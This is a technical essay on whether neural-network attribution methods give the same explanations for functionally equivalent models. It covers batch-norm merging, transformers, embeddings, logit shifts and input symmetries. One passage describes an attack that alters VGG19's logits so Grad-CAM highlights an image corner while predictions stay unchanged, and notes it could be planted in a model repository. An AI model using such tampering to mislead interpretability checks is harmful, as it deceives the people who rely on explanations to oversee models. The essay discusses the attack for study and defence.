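The chain rule also explains why equivalent networks have the same input gradients even when their weights differ, contrary to what Kindermans and colleagues expected. Guided Backprop and PatternNet can give such networks different scores, but f and g don't show this for Guided Backprop, which gives both networks the same scores at (3, 1), with no credit to x₂.

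A simpler pair does. One network returns its single input x unchanged, and the other computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x. Suppose the training data contains the values 2 and −2 equally often. At x = −2 the three methods give:

| Network | Gradient | Guided Backprop | PatternNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the second network only ReLU(−x) is on, and the backward signal reaching it is negative, so Guided Backprop discards that signal. PatternNet gives 0.5 because the output neuron's pattern divides the signal between two hidden units, only one of which is on for any input. The two networks' gradients can differ only where the function or one of its units has a kink. At x = 0, most software would return 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, because it sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0.

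### Merging batch normalization

Practitioners routinely remove batch normalization layers from trained networks without changing the function the network computes. These layers make training more stable. After training, each one subtracts a fixed mean μ from its input z, divides by a fixed standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. With s = γ/σ (where σ includes the small constant that prevents division by zero), the layer computes s(z − μ) + β. Because this is only a multiplication and an addition, a neighbouring linear layer can absorb it.

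If the linear layer w·x + b comes first, as in the image networks VGG and ResNet, the merged layer has

w_new = s·w  and  b_new = s(b − μ) + β

A neuron with weights (2, −1) and no bias receives the input (1, 0.5), so z = 1.5. The normalization layer has μ = 2, σ = 0.5, γ = −1 and β = 0, which makes s = −2, and it outputs −2 × (1.5 − 2) = 1. The merged neuron has weights (−4, 2) and a bias of 4, and it also outputs −4 + 1 + 4 = 1.

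Without merging, an LRP user has to decide how to handle relevance at the normalization layer. One common choice is to bypass the layer and pass the relevance through unchanged. Under the rule that counts only positive products, the bypass gives the first feature all the relevance, because 2 × 1 is the only positive product. After merging, the second feature gets all of it, because −4 × 1 is negative and 2 × 0.5 is positive. Merging is clearly better here, since raising the first feature lowers the output and the bypass doesn't account for the change of sign. If s is positive, merging multiplies every product by the same factor, so each feature's share of the relevance stays the same unless the rule also counts the bias.

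If the normalization layer comes first, each of the linear layer's inputs has its own μᵢ, βᵢ and sᵢ, and the merged layer has

w_new,ᵢ = sᵢwᵢ  and  b_new = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(βᵢ − sᵢμᵢ)

This merge can change LRP's scores even when every scale is positive. Suppose two activations both equal 2, normalization subtracts 1 from the first, and the next neuron adds the results to get 3. The basic rule splits the relevance of 3 into (1, 2) before merging and (1.5, 1.5) after, if the bias is left out. This is the constant-shift problem inside the network. Neither split is obviously right, because merging changes the first activation's zero point.

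DenseNet, another image network, is harder to handle because it applies normalization, then ReLU, then convolution. Merging backwards isn't straightforward because each block sends its output to all later blocks, so changing one block's weights would alter the input of many others. Pahde and colleagues instead swap the normalization layer with the ReLU and then merge it forwards into the convolution. The swap needs a modified ReLU with its threshold at z₀ = μ − β/s, the input at which the normalization layer outputs zero. The modified ReLU must pass on any x above z₀ when s is positive, or below z₀ when s is negative, and replace everything else with z₀. For negative s, their printed formula has "below −z₀", which must be a slip. In the example above, where z₀ is 2, the printed condition would replace 1.5 with 2 and change the output from 1 to 0.

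Engineers merge these layers to make models run faster. In *To Fold or Not to Fold*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) worked out which normalization layers can be merged into a network's other linear layers. On four ResNets, merging cut the running time by 35% to 54%. In their small test networks, outputs with 1,000 entries changed by at most 10⁻⁶ in total, so the original and merged networks pass a forward check. The model a company deploys may therefore get a different LRP map from the one its researchers trained.

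### Does merging improve the explanations?

Canonization means rewriting a network into a standard form before explaining it. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it with LRP on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared merging batch normalization layers with bypassing them, and judged the heatmaps by eye. Merging helped on convolutional networks. On fully connected networks with batch normalization, the maps highlighted the whole centre of the image either way, and they called these results unusable. They expected a good map to show the pixels a person would pick, which assumes that the network uses the same pixels.

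Pahde and colleagues used measurements instead of visual judgement. They computed attributions with and without canonization for four trained image classifiers, using 50 random ImageNet classes with up to 640 images per class. The table shows the results for a version of LRP that counts only positive products in convolutional layers and uses the basic rule in fully connected ones. Faithfulness is the average fall in the class score as blurred patches replace the regions with the highest attribution. Localization is the share of the attribution inside a box around the object. Sensitivity is how much the attribution changes when the image changes slightly, so lower is better.

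| Network | Faithfulness | Localization | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

DenseNet gained the most. Its faithfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.31 with Excitation Backprop, a method equivalent to LRP with positive products only. On the other three networks, localization improved but the maps became slightly less stable. The tables give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are meaningful.

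EfficientNet is the main exception. With a rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by 1, canonization lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 and localization from 0.79 to 0.73. Faithfulness also fell on a second set of photographs, Pascal VOC, from 0.18 to 0.11. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the rule suits EfficientNet badly. They may be right, but the rule had looked fine before canonization, and it seems somewhat selective to credit canonization with the gains and blame the rule for the losses.

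The choices of rule and form also interact. In a search over 2,592 settings of another LRP rule on VGG-13, canonization strongly affected which setting was most faithful in the early layers. A comparison that keeps the rule fixed may therefore favour whichever form suits that rule.

Results on questions about pictures are also mixed. For complex questions, canonization raised the share of top-scoring pixels that fell on the relevant objects from 0.54 to 0.63 with a custom version of LRP, but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 with Excitation Backprop.

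### Transformers

Merging doesn't carry over to transformers, the networks behind current language models. Their usual normalization layer computes its mean and standard deviation from each input, so there are no fixed numbers to absorb. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the usual substitute, which treats the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. This leaves the layer's output unchanged and lets LRP treat the layer as linear. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for image transformers, uses a similar rule and, as a safeguard, stops the program if any such normalization layer runs without it.

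Transformers also multiply computed values together, which causes difficulties beyond those of normalization. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the grouping of a product can change the scores from AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Computing it as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives scores of (6, 6, 12), while computing it as x₁(x₂x₃) gives (12, 6, 6).

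They then tested this on a small MNIST network with linear attention, a simplified form of the transformer's attention step that consists only of matrix products, so the multiplications can be done in either order. With the same weights in both versions, AttnLRP's maps for the two versions had an average correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients gave identical maps. Standard attention has a softmax between the two products, which rules out this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how much AttnLRP's scores would vary in a real language model.

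You et al. suggest canonizing whole attention blocks but do not test this. The three-factor product is a simple example of how it might work. If the rule treated the product as one step with three equal shares, each factor would get 8, regardless of how the brackets were placed. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline also gives each factor 8.

### A repair, or one form among many?

Networks that compute the same function can still differ after merging, so Pahde and colleagues go too far in describing the merged network as the canonical form of all such models. The networks f and g, for example, contain no normalization layers, so merging leaves both unchanged, and DeepLIFT still gives them different attributions. Merging also isn't the only way to remove a batch normalization layer. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) points out that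 one can replace the layer with a 1 × 1 convolution instead of absorbing it into a neighbour, and that relevance may then spread differently.

Canonization has a narrower but still useful effect. If everyone merges layers before explaining a model, its trained and deployed versions get the same map. When the method would otherwise bypass a layer, merging also makes it account for that layer's arithmetic, as in the example with the negative scale. Merging repairs the method in that case but is otherwise a convention, and the gains in the table are evidence that it is often a good one.

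Using internal structure on purpose can also make sense. A user who wants to trace a signal's route through the network should expect different answers for f and g.

Structure can also help a method estimate something that doesn't depend on structure. You and colleagues compared several methods with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is removed. These scores depend only on the function, but they need a separate run of the model for every word. On film-review sentences classified by the language model BERT, a version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants had an average correlation of 0.52 with them, against 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. The invariant method did worst. (On longer reviews the two LRP versions were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25, and integrated gradients was at 0.00.)

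Whether attribution scores should stay the same when layers are rewritten depends on the scores' purpose. If they are meant to estimate an effect on the output, any change is an error in the estimate, though the estimate may still be the best available for the compute it takes. If they are meant to describe the computation, the change is legitimate, but anyone who publishes an attribution map should say which form of the network it describes.

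### Attribution at an embedding layer

Integrated gradients is invariant only if it uses nothing beyond the model's function and the two ends of the path. Some newer versions use more than this. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a second model that predicts features from their causes. They claim implementation invariance only under conditions on that model and the causal graph. A tester would at least have to use the same second model for both networks.

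Embeddings are a much more common complication. An attribution method can't take the gradient with respect to a word, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". The model looks up a list of numbers for each word, called its embedding, and attribution starts from those numbers. But the embedding is itself a layer, and models that compute the same function can have different embeddings.

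Suppose a tester multiplies every embedding vector e by an invertible matrix M and multiplies the next layer's weights by M⁻¹ to compensate. The model's output for every sentence stays the same. Let Δ be the difference between a word's embedding and the baseline's, and ∇F the gradient with respect to the embedding. In the new model the difference is MΔ and the gradient is M⁻ᵀ∇F, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. Their dot product is

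(M⁻ᵀ∇F) · (MΔ) = ∇F · Δ

so M cancels. A straight path also stays straight under M, so integrated gradients gives each word the same total as before. The length of the gradient, which people also use as a score for a word, has no such protection. Here is what happens to two words when M stretches the first embedding coordinate tenfold:

| | Gradient | Difference | Dot product | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
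| Word A, original | (3, 4) | (1, 1) | 7 | 5 |
| Word A, stretched | (0.3, 4) | (10, 1) | 7 | 4.01 |
| Word B, original | (6, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 6 |
| Word B, stretched | (0.6, 0) | (5, 2) | 3 | 0.6 |

By gradient length, word B ranks first in the original model and a distant second in the stretched one. Only rotations and reflections are certain to leave the lengths alone. Adding a constant to every embedding brings back the old problem with zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, and that baseline would have to move with the rest. (The attention heads of a transformer allow similar rescalings.)

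Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, explain a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the model has an embedding for each of these three values but none for values in between. Their method builds a path from a healthy person's genotype to the patient's through the genotypes of real people in the study. Along each step it adds up the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding.

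The paper warns that the method isn't implementation invariant, because equivalent networks can have different embeddings. The warning is unnecessary when the embeddings differ only by an invertible linear change, because the scores are dot products and the method picks its path by counting the variants on which two people differ, without using the embedding.

Some rewrites of a model's layers change the attribution scores without changing the predictions. Suppose a model multiplies the copy numbers of two variants, and a patient has two copies of each. If the embeddings are the copy numbers, integrating gradients along a straight path from (0, 0) gives the scores (2, 2). If the first embedding is instead the square of the copy number (0, 1 or 4), and the next layer takes the square root, every possible patient gets the same prediction, but this patient's scores become (1.33, 2.67). The scores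 change because the two models differ at points between the valid inputs, which correspond to no possible patient.

The study also uses gradient length as evidence that the straight path crosses regions where the model behaves erratically. The average length was 2.81 along the straight path and 1.12 along the path through real genotypes. Doubling every embedding would halve both averages and keep their ratio, but stretching some directions more than others could change the ratio. The change in the model's output at each step would be a safer measure because it doesn't depend on M. The study's comparison of final scores avoids this problem, because an invertible linear change of embedding would leave both paths' rankings of the variants unchanged. Those rankings were quite different, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

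## Adding the same amount to every class score

The rewrites in the previous section kept all of a network's outputs the same, including its logits. A classifier also allows a rewrite that changes the logits but not the probabilities. For the logits z₁, …, zₙ, softmax gives class c the probability

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount g to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g), which cancels, so the probabilities stay the same. The amount must be equal for all classes but can differ between inputs, so g can be any function of the image, such as its average brightness or the value of a single pixel.

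Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, worked out what this does to gradients. Each logit's gradient changes from ∇z_c to ∇z_c + ∇g(x), and the tester is free to choose g. The gradient of the training loss doesn't change. For an image of class c, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_c, and its gradient is

−∇z_c + Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ

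Adding ∇g to every logit's gradient changes the first term of the loss gradient by −∇g and, because the probabilities add up to 1, the second by +∇g. These changes cancel, so the loss gradient stays the same. The gradient of p_c also stays the same, since it is the loss gradient multiplied by −p_c.

For example, suppose two classes have the logits z_A = 3x₁ + x₂ and z_B = x₁ + 2x₂. At the input (1, 1), the logits are 4 and 3, which gives class A a probability of 0.73. Adding g = 5x₂ to both raises them to 9 and 8, and the probability is still 0.73.

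| Quantity explained | Gradient, original network | Gradient after adding 5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | (3, 1) | (3, 6) |
| Probability of A | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |
| Log-probability of A | (0.54, −0.27) | (0.54, −0.27) |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Logit of A minus the mean logit | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

A's logit makes x₁ look three times as important as x₂ in the original network but half as important in the altered one. The score for x₂ is misleading even in the original network, because raising x₂ raises B's logit twice as much as A's and so makes A less likely.

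### Moving a heatmap to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, added the same amount to every logit of VGG19, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. The network's last pooling layer is a small grid of positions, with many channels of activations at each. To get the amount, they summed the activations at the top-left position across all channels and multiplied the sum by 10.

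They then drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for both networks. On a photograph containing a soccer ball, Grad-CAM on the altered network's logits highlighted the top-left corner instead of the ball. It highlighted the same corner for the class "maze", where the original network's map followed lines drawn on the grass. It also highlighted that corner on a picture of a dog. Grad-CAM on the probabilities gave the same maps for both networks.

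This is a proof of concept on a few images. The result for probabilities needs no larger sample, because it follows from the algebra. The logit heatmap changed even though the probabilities didn't, but the standard Grad-CAM formula doesn't obviously produce a bright corner. The formula averages gradients over all positions, so the added term raises every channel's weight by the same amount. The heatmap then gains a multiple of the total activation at each position, and that total need not be largest in the corner. Lerma and Lucas may have used a variant that multiplies gradients and activations position by position, or the corner may have had strong activations in these pictures.

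Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone with access to a model repository could alter a network this way, and that users would find the change hard to notice. This attack is easier than using a constant shift to make a cat appear in the explanation, because it doesn't require control of the preprocessing.

### Which output is the model's function?

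If the model's function is defined as its probabilities, the two versions of VGG19 are functionally equivalent, and a method that explains logits, even the plain gradient, violates implementation invariance. If the function is defined as the logits, the two versions are different models. Each map may then be right for its own model, and the test doesn't apply.

In a second paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue for using the probabilities. Training compares the probabilities with the correct labels, and nothing specifies which logits the network should produce. Even loss functions that take logits as input apply softmax internally. The argument is convincing for an ordinary classifier, because the predicted class doesn't depend on g either.

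This test doesn't apply to networks that predict several separate quantities, because each raw output has its own meaning. It also doesn't apply when a network passes each logit through its own sigmoid, as is common when an image can have several labels, because adding g to every logit changes the probabilities. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, point out that the single logit of a two-class sigmoid model plays the same role as the difference between two softmax logits. Explaining only one softmax logit therefore leaves out one of the two terms in that difference.

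Users often don't deliberately choose whether to explain logits or probabilities. Wang and Wang note that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits, so tools such as Captum explain logits even with methods designed for probabilities.

This test needs a different forward check because it changes the logits by design. The tester can compare log-probabilities instead, or confirm that the old and new logits differ by the same amount for every class.

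### What to explain instead

Several quantities are unaffected by g, and their gradients are closely related. Let α_s = p_s/(1 − p_c) be class s's share of the probability that doesn't go to class c. The contrast for class c is

∇z_c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s∇z_s

This contrast is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients. Adding ∇g to every gradient leaves the contrast unchanged because the weights add up to 1. Wang and Wang, who proposed this weighting, prove that for gradient methods, using it is equivalent to explaining the probability. More exactly, the gradient of the probability is the contrast times p_c(1 − p_c), and the gradient of the log-probability is the contrast times 1 − p_c. The gradient of the log-odds, log(p_c/(1 − p_c)), equals the contrast.

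| Probability of the class | Factor for probability | Factor for log-probability | Factor for log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

For a single input, these three quantities give the same gradient map at different scales. A small scale factor is harmless if the software rescales the map for display, but it matters when a user compares scores across images. It also matters when SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy copies of the input, because the copies on which the model is most confident get the least weight.

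Very small factors also cause numerical problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, a probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit is more than about 17 above the rest. The class's own gradient then drops out of the calculation while small contributions from the other classes' gradients remain, so even the invariance is lost. Srinivas and Fleuret add that when the loss gradient is close to zero, noise left over from training can dominate it. They also show that two models with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients. For example, a ripple only 0.001 high can change a function's slope by 10 if its frequency is high enough.

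Log-odds avoid the vanishing factor. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of the language model Llama-2, gives the example of a probability that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. The log-probability rises by only 0.01, while the log-odds rise by about 9.2. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) makes the same case for using log-odds to trace a language model's predictions back to its training examples.

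The choice among the three quantities matters more for methods that follow a path, such as integrated gradients. The factor changes along the path, so each quantity weights the points differently. In an example with VGG19, Lerma and Lucas found that switching from probabilities to log-probabilities barely changed the Grad-CAM map but visibly changed the map from RSI Grad-CAM, which follows a path.

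A user can also take one class's logit and subtract either another class's logit or the mean of all the logits. Both differences stay the same when every logit shifts by the same amount, and neither vanishes merely because the model is confident.

| Quantity explained | Unchanged by g? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | no | includes evidence that all classes share |
| Probability | yes | gradient vanishes near 0 and 1 |
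| Log-probability | yes | gradient vanishes near 1 |
| Log-odds | yes | the weights on the rivals change with the input |
| Difference between two logits | yes | the user must pick the rival, and all other classes are ignored |
| Logit minus the class mean | yes | an absurd alternative counts as much as a close one |

Wang and Wang use a bird photograph to show the drawback of comparing each class only with the highest-scoring other class. The maps for the top two species were exact opposites, and they did not show that the bird's head supported the third species more than the first.

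### Contrast or location?

Wang and Wang tested the contrast on five sets of photographs with classes that are hard to tell apart. In the set of 200 bird species, they used images on which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. On average, that species had 29% of the top two species' combined probability. They computed the Grad-CAM map for the second species, kept one group of pixels and blurred the rest. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives the second species' share of the combined probability after blurring.

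| Pixels kept | Logit map, original study | Contrast map, original study | Logit map, reproduction | Contrast map, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scores | 41% | 78% | 46% | 76% |
| Negative scores | 42% | 14% | 40% | 20% |

Keeping only the pixels that supposedly count against a species should lower its share, but with the logit map the share rose. The logit maps for the two species both highlighted the bird, so they looked much alike and couldn't show what separated the species. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the measurements but not the look of the published heatmaps, which had much smaller negative areas than theirs.

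Attribution methods often locate an object better when they explain logits. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to output a chosen class whenever an image contained a planted pattern, then measured how much of the pattern lay among the highest-scoring pixels. On three datasets, gradient and path methods located the pattern better when they explained logits. This is better evidence than overlap with a box drawn around an object, because the pattern is known to cause the prediction.

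Grad-CAM and similar methods tended to do better with probabilities. Lerma and Lucas suggest the reverse, with logits for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish when probabilities are used, and probabilities for path methods. A likely explanation is that a vanishing factor only rescales a Grad-CAM map, without changing which pixels score highest. Along a path, the probability may rise mostly in one short stretch, so integrated gradients depends heavily on the gradients there.

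Yang and colleagues also found that the gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. The three datasets differ in image size too, so the number of classes may not be the reason.

### Why logit maps usually look sensible

Logit gradients look meaningful in ordinary networks, which is odd given that anyone can add an arbitrary pattern to them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier contains an implicit model of what its images look like. They treat exp(z_c) as proportional to the joint probability of the image and class c, and Bayes' rule then gives the softmax formula. If all classes are equally common, moving the image along the gradient of z_c makes it more typical of class c.

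A change can make an image more typical of a class without distinguishing that class from others. For example, sharper fur may make a picture more typical of both dogs and cats. On this view, adding g changes the implicit model of images but not the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look meaningful when the implicit model is close to the real distribution of images.

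They tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They trained one version with score matching, a penalty that brings the implicit model closer to the data, another with a penalty that has the opposite effect, and a third with gradients kept small. To evaluate the implicit models, they started from random images, changed them to raise one class's logit, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognized the class.

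| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Small gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured the remaining accuracy. The networks trained with score matching or small gradients did best, and the one trained against score matching did worst. The order was the same when they used each of the four networks' gradients to explain the ordinary network, so the better results were not simply due to greater robustness to altered pixels.

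The experiment supports a link between the implicit model and the quality of the gradients, but smoother gradients could explain much of it. The network with small gradients had the best generated images, although it wasn't trained to model images. Score matching was also erratic, with recognition rates from 0.97% to 85.64% across 20 settings. One of those networks had 71.37% accuracy but a recognition rate of only 40.72%, well below the ordinary network's. The ordinary network's implicit model also assigned higher probability to noisy images than to real ones, so it can't fit the data very closely.

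There may be a simpler reason why ordinary logit maps aren't arbitrary. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit c is p_c minus 1 for the correct class and p_c for the others, and these derivatives add up to zero. In plain gradient descent, the updates to the last layer's weights therefore also sum to zero across classes, so training adds no component that all classes share. The random starting weights mostly average out when there are many classes, and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, shrinks what remains. The mean logit should therefore be nearly constant across inputs, and a plain logit should behave much like one with the mean subtracted.

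Consistent with this account, Wang and Wang found that with 200 bird species, subtracting the average of the other 199 classes' maps hardly changed the Grad-CAM map. They explain this partly by the division by 199, but an average of 199 maps is small only if the maps have little in common. A user can check a network by computing an attribution map for the mean logit. If that map is weak, the logit map contains little that softmax would discard, but the logit map isn't safe to use if the mean-logit map is strong, as it would be in the altered VGG19.

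Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients at all. For tests that remove pixels, they also recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy, since the logit can change without affecting the classification.

### The choice in language models

To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model applies softmax to the logits of every token in its vocabulary. Attribution studies of these models differ in whether they explain logits or probabilities. *ADAG* (2026), which traces the neurons behind a prediction, starts from the sum of the top few logits, so adding g to every logit would change its starting gradient by several times ∇g. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also explains logits and leaves probabilities to future work. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) explains the logit with three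 gradient-based methods but the probability with a method that erases words, so a difference between the methods' scores could come partly from the different targets.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. They say the result measures how much a part of the model raises the token's probability, but this is only approximately true. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of about 0.5, and some part of the model raises the first token's logit by 1 and the second's by 2. The mean over 50,000 tokens barely changes, so the part gets a positive score for the first token, even though it lowers that token's probability to about 0.27.

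The difference between two logits handles this case if the user picks the right rival answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends this measure for prompts with two natural answers, such as "Mary" and "John", because it cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally. The difference is also easy to divide among the model's parts because, unlike a probability, it is mostly linear in their contributions. However, many prompts have no single obvious rival answer.

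Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to the language model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions, explained the same generated tokens in three ways, and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens.

| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|
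| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, and g affects neither. Invariance therefore rules out the plain logit but doesn't determine which of the remaining quantities to explain. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a changing selection of subnetworks, and in a separate experiment on the same model, Nguyen found that the sum of the scores differed from the total it should equal by a median of 47%, even with 200 integration steps.

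## Using symmetries the model already has

Some networks give the same output after certain changes to their input, so a tester can pair an input with a transformed copy instead of editing any weights. The tester runs the same network on both and compares the attributions.

Three common network designs have built-in symmetries. A network that processes each item of a set separately and then adds up the results ignores the order of the items. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected nodes and then pools it over the whole graph, ignores how the nodes are numbered. A convolutional network can ignore cyclic shifts, in which values pushed off one end reappear at the other. To do so, it must pad with values from the opposite end, move its filters one position at a time, and average over all positions before classifying.

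The transformations that leave a model's output unchanged form a symmetry group, a set that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every member, and the result of applying any two members in a row. For example, the 187 cyclic shifts of a heartbeat recording with 187 time steps form a group, but rotations of up to 20° do not, because two rotations of 15° make one of 30°.

The correct result of the test depends on the type of explanation. An attribution map has a score for each position, so if a heartbeat in the input moves ten steps to the right, its scores should too, which is called equivariance. Other explanations list the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or the concepts the model detects, such as whether an object has a foot. These lists don't score positions in the input, so they should stay the same when the heartbeat moves, which is called invariance.

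### Scoring equivariance and invariance

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, propose a score for each property. Let e(x) be the explanation of input x, g a transformation, |G| the number of transformations in the group and s a measure of similarity:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(gx), g e(x)]

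For numerical explanations, s is cosine similarity, and for lists of concepts it is the share of matching entries. A perfect score is 1. Because cosine similarity ignores scale, a method that doubled every attribution after a shift would still pass.

The sum includes the transformation that leaves the input unchanged, on which any deterministic method scores 1. This has little effect when there are 187 shifts. But if the group contains only this transformation and a mirror flip, a method whose two maps have zero similarity still scores 0.5.

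Large groups require sampling. A cloud of 1,000 points has too many orderings to try them all, so Crabbé and van der Schaar drew 50 random ones for each test example. The probability that the average over the test set is off by t or more is at most 2 exp(−N_test N_samp t²/2), where N_test is the number of examples and N_samp is the number of draws for each. With t = 0.02, the bound is below 0.0001 for 1,000 examples and about 0.026 for their smallest test set, which has 433 molecules. For a single example, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

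### Why the baseline must share the symmetry

A model that adds three numbers, f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, gives the same output whatever their order. For this model, integrated gradients attributes to each number its value minus its baseline value. In this example, the input is (3, 1, 2), the baseline is (0, 0, 3), and the group consists of the three cyclic shifts.

| Shift | Input | Scores | Scores if equivariant | Cosine similarity |
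|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, −1) | (3, 1, −1) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 3, 1) | (2, 3, −2) | (−1, 3, 1) | 0.37 |
| 2 | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 3) | −0.13 |

The equivariance score is 0.41, or 0.12 if we leave out the identity shift, which always scores 1. The value 3 gets a score of 3 in the first position but 0 in the last, where the baseline is also 3. The model treats all positions alike, so the baseline alone causes the difference. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), the scores become (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which shift with the input as equivariance requires.

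Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this more generally. Integrated gradients is equivariant if the model is invariant, the transformations only rearrange input values, and every transformation leaves the baseline unchanged. The same holds for gradient times input and for methods that replace one feature at a time with its baseline value. The plain gradient is also equivariant under rearrangements, and it needs no baseline.

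A user who wants an uneven baseline can transform it together with the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proves that its method is equivariant to reflections and rotations by multiples of 90° when the baseline is transformed in this way.

This requirement can conflict with the constant-shift test. A baseline equal to the feature-by-feature average of the training data moves with any constant shift, but its values usually differ between positions, so it fails under cyclic shifts. A black baseline image passes under cyclic shifts but fails the constant-shift test when the shift is a checkerboard pattern, because the image stays black.

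The symmetry axiom that helps single out integrated gradients is too weak to detect the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) distinguishes weak symmetry, which applies only when swapping the features leaves the input unchanged, from strong symmetry, which applies to every input. For f = x + y, weak symmetry puts no constraint on the scores at (3, 1), while strong symmetry requires the two scores to swap when the input changes to (1, 3).

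### Which methods failed

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested twelve explanation methods on these models:

| Data | Model | Transformation | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat recordings | Convolutional network | Cyclic shifts in time | exact |
| Molecules (Mutagenicity) | Graph neural network | Renumbering the atoms | exact |
| 3D objects as point clouds (ModelNet40) | Deep Set | Reordering the points | exact |
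| Film reviews (IMDb) | Bag-of-words network | Reordering the words | exact |
| Pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) | Convolutional network | Cyclic shifts in two directions | exact |
| Photographs (CIFAR100, STL10) | WideResNet | Quarter turns and reflections | approximate |

Six of the methods were attribution methods: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Gradient Shap, feature ablation, feature occlusion and feature permutation. The researchers used zeros wherever a method needed a baseline, which satisfies the condition in their theorem. On the molecules and point clouds, every attribution method they could apply scored about 1 except Gradient Shap and feature permutation, which failed consistently across the experiments. In five FashionMNIST examples chosen to illustrate the failure, the Gradient Shap maps before and after a shift had similarities of only 0.06 to 0.21.

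Crabbé and van der Schaar blame the random baselines of both methods. Their explanation works well for feature permutation, which replaces a feature with its value in another example. In centred pictures of clothes, a pixel in the middle gets very different replacements from one in a corner, and more samples won't remove that difference.

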